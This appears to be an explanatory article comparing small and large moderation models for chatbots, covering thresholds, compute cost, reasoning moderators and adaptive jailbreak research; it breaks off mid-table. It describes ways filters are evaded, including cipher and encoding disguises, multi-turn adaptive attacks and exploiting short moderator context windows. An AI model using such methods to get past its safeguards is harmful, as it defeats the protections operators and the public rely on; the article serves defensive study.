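# Small and large moderation models under adaptive attack: what robustness in content filters costs

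## What content filters do, what they cost and how they are attacked

AI companies use a second model to screen their chatbots' requests and answers. This model, known as a moderator or guard model, only labels text as allowed or harmful. The large language model that writes the chatbot's answers is the guarded model. When the moderator flags a request or an answer, the user gets a refusal. Some users who want the blocked material look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a harmful answer past the safeguards.

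Moderators range from Meta's Prompt Guard, with 86 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), to models with several billion, and a company could in principle use one as large as the chatbot itself. The moderator runs on every message, so larger ones cost more to operate. A small one is cheaper, but an attacker who can try again after each refusal may find its weaknesses sooner. Researchers disagree about whether that happens, and about whether combining small and large models avoids the problem.

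### Where a filter sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys filters against jailbreaks and sorts them by whether they act before the guarded model starts on a prompt, while it computes, or after it has answered.

A filter on the prompt can stop a request before the guarded model uses any compute on it, and it usually adds little delay. But it has to predict from the request alone whether the answer will do harm, and a request that looks harmless can have a dangerous answer.

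A filter on the answer checks the text that would do the harm. But chatbots show their answers as they write them, and a filter that waits for the last word makes the user wait too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output filter, built at the AI company Anthropic, that computes a new score after every token (the unit in which language models read and write, about four characters of English) and cuts the answer off once the score gets too high. The filter can't take back text that is already on the screen, and in a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, it cut the answer off too late in 1.17% of cases.

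An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, moved to this design because some disguised answers make no sense without the prompt. The extra context also seems to help honest users. When Wang and colleagues ran WildGuard, an openly available moderator, on harmless requests that sound dangerous, it wrongly flagged more than 10% of them when it saw only the prompt and fewer than 5% when it also saw the answer. Including the answer added delay because the moderator had to wait for the guarded model to finish. Cunningham and colleagues shorten the wait by checking the answer in batches of tokens as it appears.

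Filters that act during the computation read the guarded model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while computing an answer. Building one requires access to the model's internals, so a business that rents a closed model cannot build one.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A moderation model typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and the operator blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. No threshold separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, because their scores overlap. A toxicologist and a poisoner, for example, may send nearly the same question. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more attacks but also blocks more people who meant no harm.

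The counts below are invented. They describe one moderator at two thresholds, on a service that receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. For simplicity, all the harmful requests are jailbreak attempts, and the guarded model refuses half of those that get past the moderator.

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Harmful requests missed | 40 | 10 |
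| Harmless requests flagged | 99 | 990 |
| Harmless requests passed | 9,801 | 8,910 |
| Harmful answers delivered | 20 | 5 |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 10% |
| Precision | 38% | 8% |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 5% |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the moderator flags, here 60 of 100 at the higher threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, 99 of 9,900. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 60 of 159. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum.

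Papers on moderators usually report F1 as their main figure, but F1 depends on how common harmful requests are. On a benchmark with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the same moderator has the same recall and false-positive rate as before at each threshold, but its F1 becomes 0.75 at the higher threshold and 0.90 at the lower one. The lower threshold looks better on the benchmark, even though it would block a tenth of the honest users.

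For this reason, operators tend to set an acceptable false-positive rate and measure recall at that rate. Two moderators with similar F1 scores can have very different recall when compared this way. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares a small classifier with a larger moderator that writes out its reasoning before it decides. Their F1 scores were 82.9 and 82.1 out of 100, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the small classifier caught 44.8% of harmful cases and the reasoning moderator caught 10.1%.

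Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the prompt filter and the answer filter, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding certain caps. One cap was an increase of half a percentage point in wrongly flagged conversations on a set of real multi-turn chats. An earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, while the later system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Not all of this improvement came from the thresholds, because the team had also trained the filters on many more kinds of harmless request.

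A better moderator cannot be guaranteed in general to escape the trade-off altogether. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model able to produce any finite string, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for some policies but not others. The theorem does not establish how often a real filter errs, which is what an operator wants to know.

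The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get through, but papers differ on what counts as getting through. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it passes the filter and the guarded model then gives a harmful answer. This measures what matters to the public, but it also counts the guarded model's own refusals as successes for the filter. In their tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 23.7% of attacks with no filter and 23.9% with a simple filter that looks for unnatural text. The filter let 95.8% of attacks pass, so the 23.9% figure alone would make it look far more effective than it was. Wang and colleagues therefore report the share of attacks that pass the filter separately.

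### What a moderator costs to run

A language model processes each token in a forward pass, one trip through its parameters. A common approximation is that this takes 2N arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters, because each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. The approximation leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier text, which grows with the length of the conversation, but it is good enough for comparing models.

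If a prompt and its answer total L tokens and the moderator reads them all once, the moderator uses 2 × N(moderator) × L operations and the guarded model uses 2 × N(guarded) × L, where N is the number of active parameters. The overhead is therefore roughly the moderator's active parameter count divided by the guarded model's. For a guarded model with 100 billion active parameters, a moderator with 1 billion adds about 1% to the computation, one with 8 billion adds 8%, and one as large as the guarded model doubles it.

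Sharma and colleagues estimated their filters' overhead in money rather than operations, using Anthropic's list prices per token. The filters, adapted from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and added 23.7% to the cost of running it. In a sample of real traffic, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607, so reading input made up nearly all of the work. The overhead was therefore close to the ratio of Haiku's input-token price to Sonnet's. Prices cover more than computation, so this estimate is a proxy for the number of operations.

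Moderators that reason before they decide need more compute because they generate T extra tokens. If the software keeps its intermediate results for text it has already processed, as it normally does, the compute rises from 2NL to 2N(L + T). The proportional increase is larger for shorter texts. When Sharma and colleagues had prompted models reason about the same traffic, the models wrote an average of about 233 tokens per prompt and 250 per answer. This adds about 1% to the compute needed to read a 19,323-token prompt and about 41% for a 607-token answer. For a 50-token question, 233 tokens of reasoning would increase the compute almost sixfold.

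Na's estimate is much higher. He calculates that a reasoning moderator with 1.24 billion parameters needs about a hundred times as much computation as his 395-million-parameter classifier. But he counts a full pass over the whole input for every reasoning token, as if the software did not store and reuse earlier results. When it does, the 2N rule gives a ratio of a little under four for an input of 512 tokens and 100 tokens of reasoning. His point about speed still holds, because a model generates its reasoning one token at a time, and a hundred steps in sequence take far longer than a single pass. Wang and colleagues found that GuardReasoner, the family of reasoning moderators that Na used for comparison, caused some of the longest delays in their tests, while most other filters added no more than half a second.

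### Three meanings of "cheap"

People who call a moderator cheap may mean that it has few parameters. Na's classifier is cheap in this sense, and it does the whole job alone. By the 2N rule, the compute it needs is proportional to its number of parameters.

A design can also save computation by running a large moderator only rarely. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little computation checks all traffic and passes only the suspicious cases to one that needs more. The average computation per case is c1 + e × c2, where c1 and c2 are the amounts the two stages use per case and e is the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. If the first stage uses 1% of the guarded model's computation, the second uses 10%, and the escalation rate is 10%, the cascade uses 2% on average.

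A filter can also reuse computation that the guarded model has already done. An activation probe is a very small classifier that takes the guarded model's activations as input, so processing the text, which requires the most computation, doesn't have to be repeated.

Evidence about one of these designs is weak evidence about the others. A probe has very few parameters of its own, but it uses what the guarded model has computed about the text, so a robust probe does not show that a small independent moderator would be robust. In a cascade, the large moderator makes the final decision only on cases that the first stage passes on, so an attack that the first stage classifies as harmless never reaches it.

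### Static and adaptive attacks

Most published figures on moderation models come from static attack sets, which are fixed collections gathered without reference to the filter under test. These sets are convenient because every filter faces the same inputs and anyone can repeat the test. But real attackers drop attacks that fail and vary those that nearly work. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to how the particular filter behaves.

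A high score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a filter will withstand a persistent attacker. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 300 attempts gets at least one through with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that has learned to recognize a family of attacks will block all its variants, which helps the defender, while an attacker who learns from each refusal succeeds more often than this calculation predicts. Testing against a fixed list measures neither effect. The list may also be in the filter's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

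Wang and colleagues tested the prompt-reading version of GuardReasoner against both fixed and adaptive attacks. None of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet got a harmful answer. An adaptive method that plans its attack over several turns of conversation succeeded in 92% of attempts, about as often as with no filter. However, two other adaptive methods succeeded in only 3% and 1% of attempts. An attack can therefore be adaptive and still weak, and surviving one such attack is little evidence that a filter is robust.

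In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) fitted their attacks to twelve published defenses and broke most of them with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They gave the attacker ample computing power to test whether a defense could be broken at all, so their results don't show how much computing power an attack needs.

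The effort an attack takes matters because a single filter failure seldom leads to catastrophe. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without expertise who wants to make, say, a chemical weapon needs detailed and correct answers to a long series of questions. They most fear the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Tests for universal jailbreaks count how many of a set of target questions a strategy unlocks and how many hours people needed to find it, which a plain attack success rate leaves out.

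### Four positions

Na argues that a small moderator is enough, because his single-pass classifier matches larger reasoning moderators on the standard benchmarks. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, give a reason to think a large one is needed. Under a cryptographic assumption, some language models have harmful prompts that no filter can distinguish from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. Cunningham and colleagues propose combining the two, using probes and small classifiers to screen everything and a larger moderator to judge what looks suspicious. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that some adversarial prompts will evade any filter's rules, so defenders should keep looking for new attacks and updating the rules to make attacks harder.

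## The case that small moderators are enough

A moderator chooses from a short list of labels. It decides whether a prompt is harmful and sometimes also whether the answer is harmful or is a refusal. Na calls this a bounded labelling decision and contrasts it with mathematics, where each step of a solution builds on the one before. Earlier research found that writing out intermediate steps helps language models mainly with mathematics and symbolic puzzles, so he doubts that it helps a moderator much. He also argues that a small classifier can use all its capacity for the decision, while a model that writes its verdict must also produce fluent text.

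The argument includes a claim about reasoning and a claim about size. Evidence for one does not automatically support the other, because a large moderator can work without reasoning and a small one can reason at length.

### Training the same model with and without reasoning

Several groups had reported that moderators improved when they reasoned before deciding, but the moderators they compared also differed in architecture, size or training data. Na changed only the reasoning. He used GuardReasoner's public training data, which has 127,465 conversations, each with the correct labels and written reasoning. He trained one copy of a Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters to write the reasoning and then the labels, and another copy to write only the labels. He repeated each training run three times with different random seeds.

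On 13 public test sets, the copy that reasoned had an average F1 of 81.35 out of 100, and the label-only copy had 81.42. The difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. The published GuardReasoner of the same size, which was trained through a longer process, scored 82.05, so its full training gained 0.63 points over the label-only copy.

Na then trained LeanGuard, the small classifier he recommends, on the same data. It is an encoder, which reads the whole text in one pass and outputs a label without generating text. With 395 million parameters, it scored 82.90, slightly above the 82.50 of the published 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. It needs a hundredth of the compute of the 1.24-billion-parameter reasoning moderator by Na's estimate, or about a quarter by the 2N rule. Because LeanGuard also differs from the Llama models in architecture and started from a newer pretrained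 model, Na claims only that a small classifier can be sufficient. His evidence against reasoning comes from the two Llama copies.

To find out why reasoning made no difference, Na had the reasoning moderator reason about the same inputs several times. The majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of them. He concludes that the model reaches a verdict first and then writes a justification. But the model may need to reason even if it reaches the same verdict each time. In a more direct test, Na trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning, then applied it to earlier states. The average probability of harm was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

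*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that reasoning can greatly change a model's verdict. The team interrupted a model's reasoning after each token, made it give a verdict and recorded the probability it assigned to "unsafe". For one harmless request, the probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average for harmless requests that the model ended up flagging also rose steadily. Some of that rise comes from selection, because the team looked only at cases that ended in a wrong flag, but the 9% starting probability still shows that the verdict in that case was not settled before the reasoning began.

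Chegini and colleagues also found that reasoning improved overall accuracy, by up to 11.1% among their fine-tuned models. They measured accuracy rather than F1, and their fine-tuned safety moderator had 8 billion parameters. They trained it on data that included reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage when they switched the reasoning off, whereas Na's label-only copy never learned to reason. Na's result is good evidence that a small model trained to give labels loses nothing by skipping the reasoning, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of larger models.

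### What extra parameters buy

GuardReasoner comes in three sizes trained with the same recipe, so comparing their scores helps to isolate the effect of size. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters raised F1 from 82.33 to 83.11 on AEGIS2.0, from 87.53 to 89.02 on WildGuardMix and from 71.31 to 74.80 on ToxicChat. These are small gains for eight times the parameters. But GuardReasoner's training data drew on the same three collections, so the test prompts resembled those it was trained on.

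The French AI company Mistral makes a stronger claim for its 3-billion-parameter moderator, Shieldstral. The operator gives it a text and a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and it computes a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 84.9 on text benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reasons before deciding, got the same score at its highest reasoning effort. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters scored 84.0 and Llama Guard 4 with 12 billion scored 69.1. Size is a poor guide to how well a moderator does on these tests.

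Mistral's paper describes the OpenAI model as nearly seven times larger, but the differences in computation and memory are smaller than that. The OpenAI model uses a mixture-of-experts design, so only some of its parameters process any given token. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 20.9 billion parameters for the underlying model, 3.6 billion of them active, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page lists the same active count for the moderator. By the 2N rule, the moderator needs about 20% more computation per token than a 3-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters. The memory gap is smaller because OpenAI stores most of the parameters in a compressed format. The model takes up 12.8 gibibytes, while 3 billion parameters at the usual two bytes each take up about 6 gigabytes.

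Most of the extra computation comes from the reasoning. If an exchange is 1,000 tokens long and the OpenAI model generates 500 tokens of reasoning, it uses 1.8 times as much computation as Shieldstral, and the delay grows by a larger factor.

Shieldstral can lose this advantage when an operator has many rules. The question comes before the text in its input, so the model's processing of the text depends on the question, and the software can't reuse that work for the next question. Checking ten rules separately takes ten passes over the text. Asking one general question about whether the content is harmful takes one pass, but the operator loses the control over individual rules that Mistral advertises.

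Calvi and colleagues also tested how well moderators apply rules they did not see in training. They wrote a new set of categories and, for each one, paired texts that broke the rule with texts that broke only a neighbouring rule. A moderator asked about physical violence had to flag a description of an assault and pass a description of a kidnapping. Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3, compared with 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The latter is larger and also reasons, so the test can't separate the effects of size and reasoning. Nemotron-3.5-Safety, which has 4 billion parameters and reasons on this test, scored 91.8 according to The Decoder, so reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

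Training data mattered far more than either. On a similar set of unfamiliar rules, an early version of Shieldstral trained only on public data had an F1 of 61.1. When the team added examples that a language model had written to illustrate fine distinctions between categories, F1 rose to 84.4. The team used about 54.1 million training examples in all, more than 400 times as many as Na. A company can therefore save on running costs with a small moderator and still spend heavily on preparing the data.

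Islam and Surdeanu's own moderator, LEG, provides the clearest sign that size can matter. LEG is an encoder that also marks the words behind its classification. They built it in three sizes and trained each size on one dataset at a time. The scores below are for the versions trained on WildGuardMix.

| LEG's parameters | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on AEGIS2.0 | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 83.31 | 81.64 | 47.61 |
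| 86 million | 86.87 | 82.07 | 55.30 |
| 304 million | 87.74 | 81.59 | 61.67 |

On the familiar dataset, the largest version of LEG came close to WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter moderator trained on the same data, which scored 88.9. Size made no difference on AEGIS2.0 but added 14 points on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. Na quotes a ToxicChat score of 70.8 for WildGuard, about nine points above LEG's best, though the two evaluations may not match exactly. The pattern changed when Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG on ToxicChat instead, as size then helped most on ToxicChat itself and much less on the other two datasets. A small moderator can evidently keep up on material like its training data, but it may not keep up elsewhere.

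Na accepts that his own tests might be too easy. His results could mean that moderators don't need to reason, or that current benchmarks aren't hard enough for reasoning to make a difference. He expects reasoning to help with policies that combine several conditions or require looking something up.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard moderators read a written policy that the operator supplies with each request, as *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. OpenAI tested them with several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if every label was right. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports that the 20b version was right in 43.6% of cases and the 120b version in 46.3%. The general-purpose model from which OpenAI built the 20b version scored 32.1%, so training for the task added 11.5 points, while using the much larger version added another 2.7. The much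 more general gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%.

These results support the view that a model's size makes little difference, even on a hard test. They aren't evidence against reasoning, because all these models reason. TechInformed reports OpenAI as saying that large classifiers trained on labelled examples can still outperform the reasoning models on some complex risks, and that compute and delay can make it impractical to run the reasoning models on all traffic.

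### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Label-only moderators have their largest advantage when the operator can tolerate only a few false alarms. In Na's comparison at a false-positive rate of 1%, the LeanGuard classifier caught 44.8% of harmful cases, while GuardReasoner, a 1.24-billion-parameter reasoning moderator with a similar F1, caught only 10.1%.

Suppose, for example, that two moderators each judge 1,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and at a threshold of 0.5 each flags 30 harmless and 80 harmful requests. The operator will accept only ten false alarms, so the threshold has to rise until 20 of the 30 pass. The first moderator scores most of its false alarms between 0.5 and 0.8, and most harmful requests higher. Raising its threshold to 0.8 clears 20 false alarms and still catches, say, 55 harmful requests. The second moderator scores everything it flags at about 0.99,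 with harmful and harmless requests in no particular order. Any threshold that clears two-thirds of its false alarms also lets through about two-thirds of the harmful requests it had flagged, so it catches only about 27.

Rescaling the second moderator's scores would not help because, as Na points out, recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the moderator ranks the requests, and rescaling does not change the ranking.

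Chegini and colleagues found the same effect within a single model. At a 1% false-positive rate, their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter moderator caught 40.0% of harmful cases without reasoning and 13.8% with it. When it reasoned, most of its scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. Without reasoning, it gave more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes tended to be in that range. At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning moderator caught 76.9% of harmful cases but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When its false-positive rate was held to 5%, it caught 46.0%.

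Without reasoning, Chegini and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as LeanGuard, although the two studies averaged scores across their test sets differently. Most of the gap between LeanGuard and GuardReasoner therefore probably comes from reasoning rather than size. An operator could get the same benefit from a large moderator that only outputs a label.

Reasoning does not always reduce recall at strict thresholds. Chegini and colleagues also tested models that check whether an answer agrees with a source document. On questions about COVID-19, a 32-billion-parameter model caught 70.6% of wrong answers at a 1% false-positive rate with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, it made so few false alarms on that dataset that its confidence did little to reduce recall. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%, but the operator then has to pay to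 run both.

Even LeanGuard missed more than half of the harmful cases with false positives limited to 1%, and that limit is lenient. A service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them. Chegini and colleagues write that deployed classifiers often need false positive rates below 1%, and Anthropic's filters in the study by Sharma and colleagues raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. A stricter threshold can't raise recall, so at a rate below 1% LeanGuard would catch at most 44.8% of harmful cases on these benchmarks, and probably fewer.

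The true figure on a live service could be higher. Some benchmarks contain many harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a moderator that flags 1% of those would flag a smaller share of the ordinary requests that make up most traffic. Wrong labels also distort the result. Calvi and colleagues found that many public safety datasets label harmless content as harmful or the reverse, and they removed examples where a language model disagreed with the label. If 2% of the examples labelled harmless are harmful, a perfect moderator would appear to have a false-positive rate of 2%. Some of the reasoning moderators' confident mistakes may come from wrong labels. Shieldstral's published scores don't help here, because Calvi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 instead of fixing the false-positive rate.

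### Noisy labels, new policies and attackers

Na also argues that heavier moderators are no more robust, and his evidence is mostly about mistakes in the training labels. When he flipped some of the labels before training LeanGuard, its F1 fell from 83.04 with clean labels to 82.16 with 10% flipped and 80.56 with 30% flipped. This would reassure an operator whose training data comes from hurried human labellers. But Na compared LeanGuard with a smaller label-only model, which lost F1 almost twice as fast. He did not train a reasoning moderator on the flipped labels, so the experiment can't show that reasoning moderators cope worse.

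A classifier that copes with wrong labels also won't necessarily cope with attackers. Random errors are scattered across the training data, so a classifier with enough correct examples can still learn the general pattern. But an attacker looks for particular inputs that the finished classifier gets wrong and reuses them. The scores given above for LeanGuard, Shieldstral and LEG all come from static test sets, so they don't show how these moderators would fare against such an attacker. That is no reason to prefer reasoning moderators, though, since GuardReasoner stopped almost nothing when Wang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack spread over several turns of conversation.

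Small label-only moderators are easier to update after someone discovers a new attack. Trained on about 32,000 conversations, a quarter of the training data, LeanGuard reached an F1 of 81.43, within 0.62 points of the 1.24-billion-parameter GuardReasoner trained on all of it. An operator can collect this smaller set of labelled examples more easily and retrain the moderator more often. Training a reasoning moderator also requires a written explanation for each example, and Na argues that the operator has to produce these again whenever the policy changes.

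Much of this saving comes from dropping the explanations, so a larger label-only moderator would share it. Moderators that take their rules from the operator at run time need no retraining for many policy changes, because the operator can rewrite the question or the policy. Rewriting a rule is less likely to fix a disguised attack, since the existing rule may already forbid the content and the moderator may have failed to recognize it. Fixing that failure requires examples of the attack, which may already have succeeded against someone by the time the operator has them.

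### Using a small model to predict the answer

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, propose having a very small language model answer the prompt first, so that a prompt filter has some idea of the answer without waiting for the guarded model. The draft answers don't need to be good, because no user sees them. They only have to show whether the prompt tends to draw out harmful text.

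The idea relies on jailbreaks written for one model often working on others. Cai and colleagues took jailbreaks aimed at models with up to 72 billion parameters, gave them to much smaller models, and asked for 20 answers to each prompt. Ordinary prompts almost never produced a harmful answer, but many jailbreaks produced at least a few. The safeguard therefore uses a model with 125 or 135 million parameters to draft 20 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 2, a moderator with 8 billion parameters, then judges each draft together with the prompt. If it finds more than 15% of the drafts unsafe, the prompt is never sent to the guarded model.

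The 125-million-parameter draft model lowered the share of attacks that got past the safeguard by an average of 32.4%, compared with having Llama Guard 2 read only the prompts. The reduction ranged from an average of 57% for one automated attack method to 7.74% for another. Both designs accepted 98% of harmless prompts, so the drafts caused no noticeable increase in false alarms. But a 2% false-positive rate is still high for a live service, especially since these prompts were ordinary writing and reasoning tasks.

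Cai and colleagues also compared the safeguard with running Llama Guard 2 on the guarded model's finished answer. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the guarded model, the drafts cut the time needed by 97.07%. This figure covers only attacks that the safeguard correctly blocked, where it saves the time of writing an answer. A user with a harmless prompt still has to wait for the full answer after the drafts pass, although the team measured only 0.59% more delay in those cases.

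The extra computation may be harder to ignore. If each draft is 100 tokens long, the 8-billion-parameter judge has to read 2,000 tokens of drafts for every prompt. By the 2N rule, that takes as much computation as generating about 230 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. The safeguard as a whole is therefore not a small moderator, even though the small model uses almost no computation to write the drafts.

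It also matters which small model writes the drafts. The 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 gave harmful answers to far fewer of the jailbreaks than its predecessor of the same size. The safeguard works because the draft model is easy to fool, so an operator who switches to a better-behaved one could weaken the safeguard.

An attacker who knows about the drafts would look for a prompt that gets a harmful answer from the large model and harmless ones from the small model. Cai and colleagues argue that such prompts are hard to find automatically because the two models split text into different tokens, but they did not test this with an attack. The failure rates they measured come from jailbreaks aimed only at the large models.

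## The case that a moderator must be nearly as capable as the model it guards

An attacker could exploit the difference between the small and large models in Cai and colleagues' safeguard, and small moderators in general may have a similar weakness. If the guarded model can interpret a request that the moderator can't, the moderator may fail to detect the harm and let the request through.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the example of a text encoding that some large models can read. A filter built on a model that can't decode it would miss an encoded request or answer. They concluded that a safeguard may need to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, a condition they called safety-capability parity.

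### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from the claim that the guarded model understands some content that the moderator doesn't. Such gaps exist even between models from the same company. In the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 could not.

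The argument also depends on attackers being able to find such content, and there is good evidence that they can. Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers.

Finally, the argument holds only if the gap between the moderator and the model persists. Wei and colleagues point out that new abilities appear unpredictably as models improve, so an operator can't list in advance everything a filter will have to recognize. An operator who upgrades the guarded model and keeps the old moderator may open a new gap without knowing it.

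But a moderator can block a disguised request without understanding it, by learning to treat the disguise itself as suspicious. Zhu and colleagues tried their jailbreaks on Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier with 25 harmful biology questions, and most of the jailbreaks almost never got through. Anthropic may have had an advantage, since many of these attacks came from its own bug bounty program and it could have trained the classifier on them.

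A moderator that blocks whatever it can't interpret will also block some legitimate prompts, because people have honest reasons to send encoded data, source code and text in rare scripts. It can catch disguised prompts only if they look different from ordinary ones.

### A theorem about faster filters

Ball and colleagues prove a theorem about a filter that reads only the prompt. The filter's designers may send the model any prompts during training, but the finished filter can't read the model's internals. The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts are varied and that the filter accepts them with high probability, which rules out a filter that blocks everything.

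The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create, but solving one takes at least a set amount of computation, however many processors the solver uses. Cryptographers have proposed several, all based on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

Under this assumption, for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a quick way to write harmful prompts for it that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. Only the model has enough time to uncover the harmful request. The filter's recall on these attacks would therefore be almost the same as its false-positive rate, so a filter that accepts 99% of innocent prompts would also accept about 99% of the attacks.

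The theorem proves only that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues design one for the proof. In the first version of the paper, they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. The revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), defends the approach by arguing that an outside body may impose a filter on models it can't inspect. Such a filter has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough to show that it fails. However, an operator only needs a filter that works for its own model, and the theorem doesn't show that this model is vulnerable. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result.

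The theorem also limits the filter's running time rather than its number of parameters. The steps of a time-lock puzzle must be done in sequence, so extra parameters don't help without extra time. A small moderator that reasons at length could run for longer than a large one that reads the prompt once. The theorem doesn't give a figure for "significantly faster", so nobody can use it to calculate whether a moderator needs a tenth or half of the guarded model's computation. It also doesn't cover filters that read the guarded model's activations.

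Two other results from Ball and colleagues count against making the filter as capable as the model as a solution. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter as powerful as the model can't detect the harmful prompts. They also prove that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The second result applies when harm is hard to judge from the text, as with a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Usable instructions for a weapon are probably closer to the easy case, provided the answer isn't also disguised.

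Ball and colleagues also object to making the filter as capable as the model. If such a filter can be trusted, they see little reason to keep using the untrusted model, and if it can't, someone has to align the filter too. This problem is serious when the model itself is the threat, but it matters less when the threat comes from users, because an operator can train a second copy of the model only to judge requests, which roughly doubles the computation.

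The revised paper adds experiments with real moderators. Of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, 34.4% got past Llama Guard 2 and 79.5% got past Google's 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. The team then disguised the prompts in five ways. Depending on the disguise, 66% to 88% got past Llama Guard 2 and 78% to 92% got past ShieldGemma. This shows that simple disguises can defeat a moderator of ordinary size. But the team gives only two examples of a commercial model answering a disguised prompt, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often such attacks succeed from start to finish.

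The team also tested each moderator on answers from three models it chose because they answer harmful questions. Llama Guard 2 passed 58.9% of the answers from the 3-billion-parameter model, 61.3% from the 7-billion and 67.4% from the 24-billion. ShieldGemma's pass rate also rose with model size. A growing capability gap between moderator and model would produce this pattern, but the three models come from different families, and some of the answers that passed may have been harmless.

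### Filters that read less text than the model

A moderator can also miss content because it doesn't read enough text at once. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that small moderators often read only 512 tokens at a time, while the models they guard read far more. It cites research by Zhou and colleagues in which an attack that exploited this mismatch got past the 86-million-parameter version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 every time.

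A moderator that stops after 512 tokens would read less than 3% of the average input that Sharma and colleagues reported, which was 19,323 tokens long. The operator can have the moderator read the prompt in pieces, but each piece may look harmless even if the whole prompt is harmful.

A moderator that reads an input in pieces also raises more false alarms. An input of 19,323 tokens makes 38 pieces. If the moderator wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces and its mistakes are independent, it flags 1 − 0.999^38, or about 3.7%, of harmless inputs that long. Mistakes within one document are probably related, so the real figure would be lower, but the operator would still need a stricter threshold for flagging each piece, which lowers recall.

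This weakness comes from the limit on how much text the moderator reads, so the operator can fix it without adding parameters by choosing a small model with a longer window. Having that model read the whole prompt takes more computation than reading only the start, but much less than running a large moderator on all of it.

### When the larger moderator is right

An operator who pays for a larger moderator wants it to catch the smaller one's mistakes. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3. On 1,689 exchanges from the WildGuardMix test set, the small version was wrong and the large one was right in 5.09% of cases (about 86).

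| Moderator | F1 | Exchanges decided by the large version |
|---|---|---|
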